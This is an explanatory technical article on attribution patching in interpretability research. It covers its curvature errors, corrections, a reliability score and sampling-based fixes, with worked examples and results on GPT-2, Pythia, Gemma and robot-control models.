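Searches that began with the same prompt also reached different final activations, because the swaps to try are chosen at random. The typical spread was 20% of the highest activation in a large text collection. Cardoso and colleagues' own method starts with a gradient-free beam search, then mixes gradient-guided swaps with swaps from the model's predictions. It found a higher activation than the purely gradient-guided search for 70.4% of 486 features.

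### Replacing an activation inside the network

Researchers use activation patching to find out which internal components produce a behaviour. In the indirect-object task, for example, a good model continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A researcher runs the model on the prompt with the names swapped and stores the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between token positions. The researcher then runs the original prompt with that stored output in place of the head's own. If the score for "Mary" falls sharply, the head matters for choosing the name.

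Let a be the component's activation on the original prompt, a + δ its activation on the other one, and M the measured output as a function of this activation alone. The true effect is

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$$

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates this effect from the gradient:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

If δ sets the activation to zero, the estimate is gradient times input with the sign reversed.

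Here the second prompt determines the change δ, so we don't have to choose a budget or find the best direction, as we did in the earlier searches. The gradient only has to predict what happens along one straight line. This is easier because a faster rise in some other direction can't make the prediction wrong.

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component. This is manageable for the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, but Gemma-2-9B has about 602,000 feed-forward neurons. Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass in total, because a single backward pass computes the gradient for every component.

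### Curvature along the patch

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of this estimate into two parts:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

H is the Hessian of M at a. The first part is the effect of constant curvature, and the remainder Φ comes from changes in curvature along δ. If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance, the remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. A Hessian-vector product gives the first part, which can be added to the estimate to correct it. This takes a second backward pass, and on Pythia-410M it increased the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

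Dividing the change in a long patch into K equal steps, and computing a new gradient and correction at the start of each, shrinks the bound on the total error by a factor of K².

The steps can be necessary when an output levels off. For example, M(a) = 1 − e^(−a) has a gradient of 1 and a second derivative of −1 at the starting point a = 0.

| Change δ | True effect | Gradient estimate | One correction | Five corrected steps |
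|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.393 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 3 | −1.5 | 0.885 |

One correction removes most of the error for the short change, but for the long one it increases the error from 2.05 to 2.45 and gives the effect the wrong sign. The correction assumes that the slope keeps falling at its initial rate, so the predicted output rises at first and then drops steeply, while the real output flattens out.

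Zhang and Wang found both cases in real models. To measure error, they averaged the absolute errors for the five heads with the largest true effects and divided by the range of true effects. In the factual task, the model completes a statement of fact, and the second prompt has a random token in one position.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
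| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |

On Pythia-410M, the patches were too long for a single correction, which overshot as in the example. Using five steps fixed this, but the result was only slightly better than the uncorrected estimate.

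Curvature doesn't seem to explain all of the remaining error. Any method that follows the patch from one end to the other should converge on the true effect with enough steps, but on Pythia-410M, Integrated Gradients along the same path had an error of 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35. The estimates and the measurements may therefore not be of exactly the same intervention.

The fast version of the correction can also introduce errors. Zhang and Wang define each head's correction for a patch to that head alone, but they describe computing the corrections for all heads from one Hessian-vector product, which includes interactions between heads. For example, if M = a₁a₂ at (1, 1), raising either activation alone by 1 raises the output by 1, exactly as the gradient predicts. A joint product in which both activations rise by 1 would add 0.5 to each estimate, making both wrong.

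### A score that flags doubtful estimates

Zhang and Wang's reliability score compares the correction with the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}$$

A high score means low reliability. In the levelling-off example, the score is 0.25 for the short change and 1.5 for the long one. Zhang and Wang recommend treating estimates with scores above 0.3 as suspect.

For example, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 detects repeated names, and its true effect on the indirect-object task is 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so anyone who kept only the top 20 heads would miss it. The correction raises the rank to 12th and the estimate to 0.404, which is still only about half the true effect. Because the correction is 1.32 times the original estimate, the score flags this head clearly.

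The score flags most bad estimates, but it also flags many good ones. In 3,600 tests on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all estimates, and only 36% of those were off by that much. Excluding the quarter of cases with the smallest patches or the smallest effects made the score much more accurate at separating good estimates from bad ones.

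Zhang and Wang suggest computing the score for every component and correcting only those it flags. On GPT-2, they report that this gives 97% of the benefit of correcting every component with 28% of the computation. However, the numerator of the score is twice the size of the correction, so computing the score exactly already gives the correction. Flagging can save time only if the next step takes more computation, such as a correction in several steps or an exact patch.

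### Correcting many estimates with a few measurements

Exact patches can also improve the estimates for components that nobody has patched. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, measures a small sample of components exactly, takes the median of their errors, and adds it to the estimates for the remaining components.

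The sample takes the same number of components from each of eight groups, which are ordered from the smallest estimates to the largest. The remaining measurements go to the components with the largest estimates, and the exact values replace those estimates. The median works better than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.9, the median is 0.02 and the mean is 0.196, and using the mean would make most of the estimates less accurate.

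Zhang and colleagues ran Guided-AP on Gemma-2-9B with 256 exact measurements in each tested layer of 14,336 neurons. Compared with spending the same time exactly measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates, it lowered the average error by 17% on the indirect-object task, 20% on subject-verb agreement and 26% on factual completion. On Qwen3-32B, where the measurements covered only 1% of the neurons in a layer, it lowered the error by 14% to 18%.

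The errors were small even before correction, though. After correction, they totaled between 0.7% and 1.2% of the total effect, and both approaches identified the ten most important neurons almost perfectly. So the correction matters mainly for getting accurate values for thousands of weaker neurons. On the indirect-object task, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to bring the error below 1%, while exact measurements alone took 16.4 seconds. On subject-verb agreement, 32 exact measurements were enough and took less time than Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP didn't bring the error below 1%.

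A representative sample of components is essential for measuring the error. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the components with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled for Gemma on the indirect-object task.

Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in each head's estimated average effect on factual completion by 75% to 79% on two Qwen models. But the same method raised the error by 52% on the indirect-object task with Qwen2.5-7B, probably because the earlier measurements came disproportionately from prompts on which a head had a large estimated effect.

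### Which nonlinear steps cause the error?

Layer normalisation was one suspected cause. It rescales the activations at each token position by their standard deviation, so the gradient can fail to reflect the effect of a patch. For example, if the patch points in the same direction as the existing activations, a small version of it only scales them up, and the normalisation cancels this out.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by removing the rescaling from GPT-2 and fine-tuning the model to work without it. They compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 indirect-object prompts. Attribution patching was no more accurate in this model than in one that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation. Without normalisation, the average error was 0.026 higher, which is small compared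 with the standard deviation between layers (0.082). Other nonlinear steps, such as the softmax in the attention heads, must therefore cause most of the error in this model.

Zhang and Wang's results for individual neurons seem to conflict with their argument that the error comes mainly from the later network's response and much less from the patched component's own nonlinearity. They patched neurons in Pythia-410M before and after the activation function, the nonlinear step that produces a neuron's output. Replacing either value with its counterpart from the other prompt has the same effect on the later layers, yet the median error was 35.2% before the activation function and 4.3% after it. The samples differed in size, but such a large gap suggests that most of the error for these neurons comes from treating their own activation function as a straight line.

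As evidence against this explanation, Zhang and Wang report that a correction based only on the curvature of the activation function gave errors above 750%. But the formula they give for this correction leaves out how strongly the neuron affects the output. If s is the activation function and z its input, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2}{dz^2}M(s(z)) = M'(s(z))\,s''(z) + M''(s(z))\,s'(z)^2$$

Their formula uses s″(z) without the factor M′. A neuron with a sharply curved activation function but almost no influence on the output would therefore get a large, unnecessary correction.

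The accuracy of attribution patching also differs greatly between models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They changed the instruction, for instance from "left" to "right", and compared the estimated and measured effects of patching the layers that generate the movements. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089, indistinguishable from zero, in π0.5.

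Changes of direction caused the worst errors in π0.5. In several layers, the gradient predicted an effect close to zero or slightly positive, while the measured effect was strongly negative. Leaving out these changes raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, which is still weak. Attribution patching worked well on GR00T N1.7, but that result did not carry over to π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that nonlinear effects build up over the later layers, but the two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

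### Checks before trusting a gradient score

A practitioner can check the gradient estimate for a token swap by running one forward pass with the new token in place. For internal components, they can patch a sample of the components exactly and plot the measured effects against the estimates, using the same model, task and type of change as in the main analysis. The signs matter as much as the sizes, because a component that helps and one that hurts need opposite explanations.

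The sample should include components with small estimates. Checking only the 20 highest-ranked heads of GPT-2 would confirm that most of them matter, but it would miss a head ranked 27th that should be ranked 7th. If exact patches of low-ranked components show large effects, the ranking isn't safe to use for discarding components.

For neurons, attribution patching works better when applied after the activation function. On Pythia-410M, this gave an error of 4.3%, compared with 11.7% for the second-order correction applied before the activation function, and it needs no extra backward pass.

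The reliability score can help decide where to run further exact patches, but a low score doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Suppose the output is M(a) = a + 3·ReLU(a − 0.5) and the patch raises a from 0 to 1. The curvature at the start is zero, so the score is zero, its best possible value. The gradient there is 1, which gives an estimate of 1, but the true effect is 2.5 because the slope rises to 4 halfway along. A large difference between a five-step correction and a one-step correction is another warning sign, and an exact patch is then safer.

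Even when the gradient and activation patching agree perfectly, both can miss components that back each other up, because they consider one component at a time. Suppose the output is M = 1 − ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂), with both activations at 1. Setting either activation to zero leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are zero, so both methods give each component an effect of zero. But setting both activations to zero lowers the output to 0. A researcher has to patch components together to find such backups.
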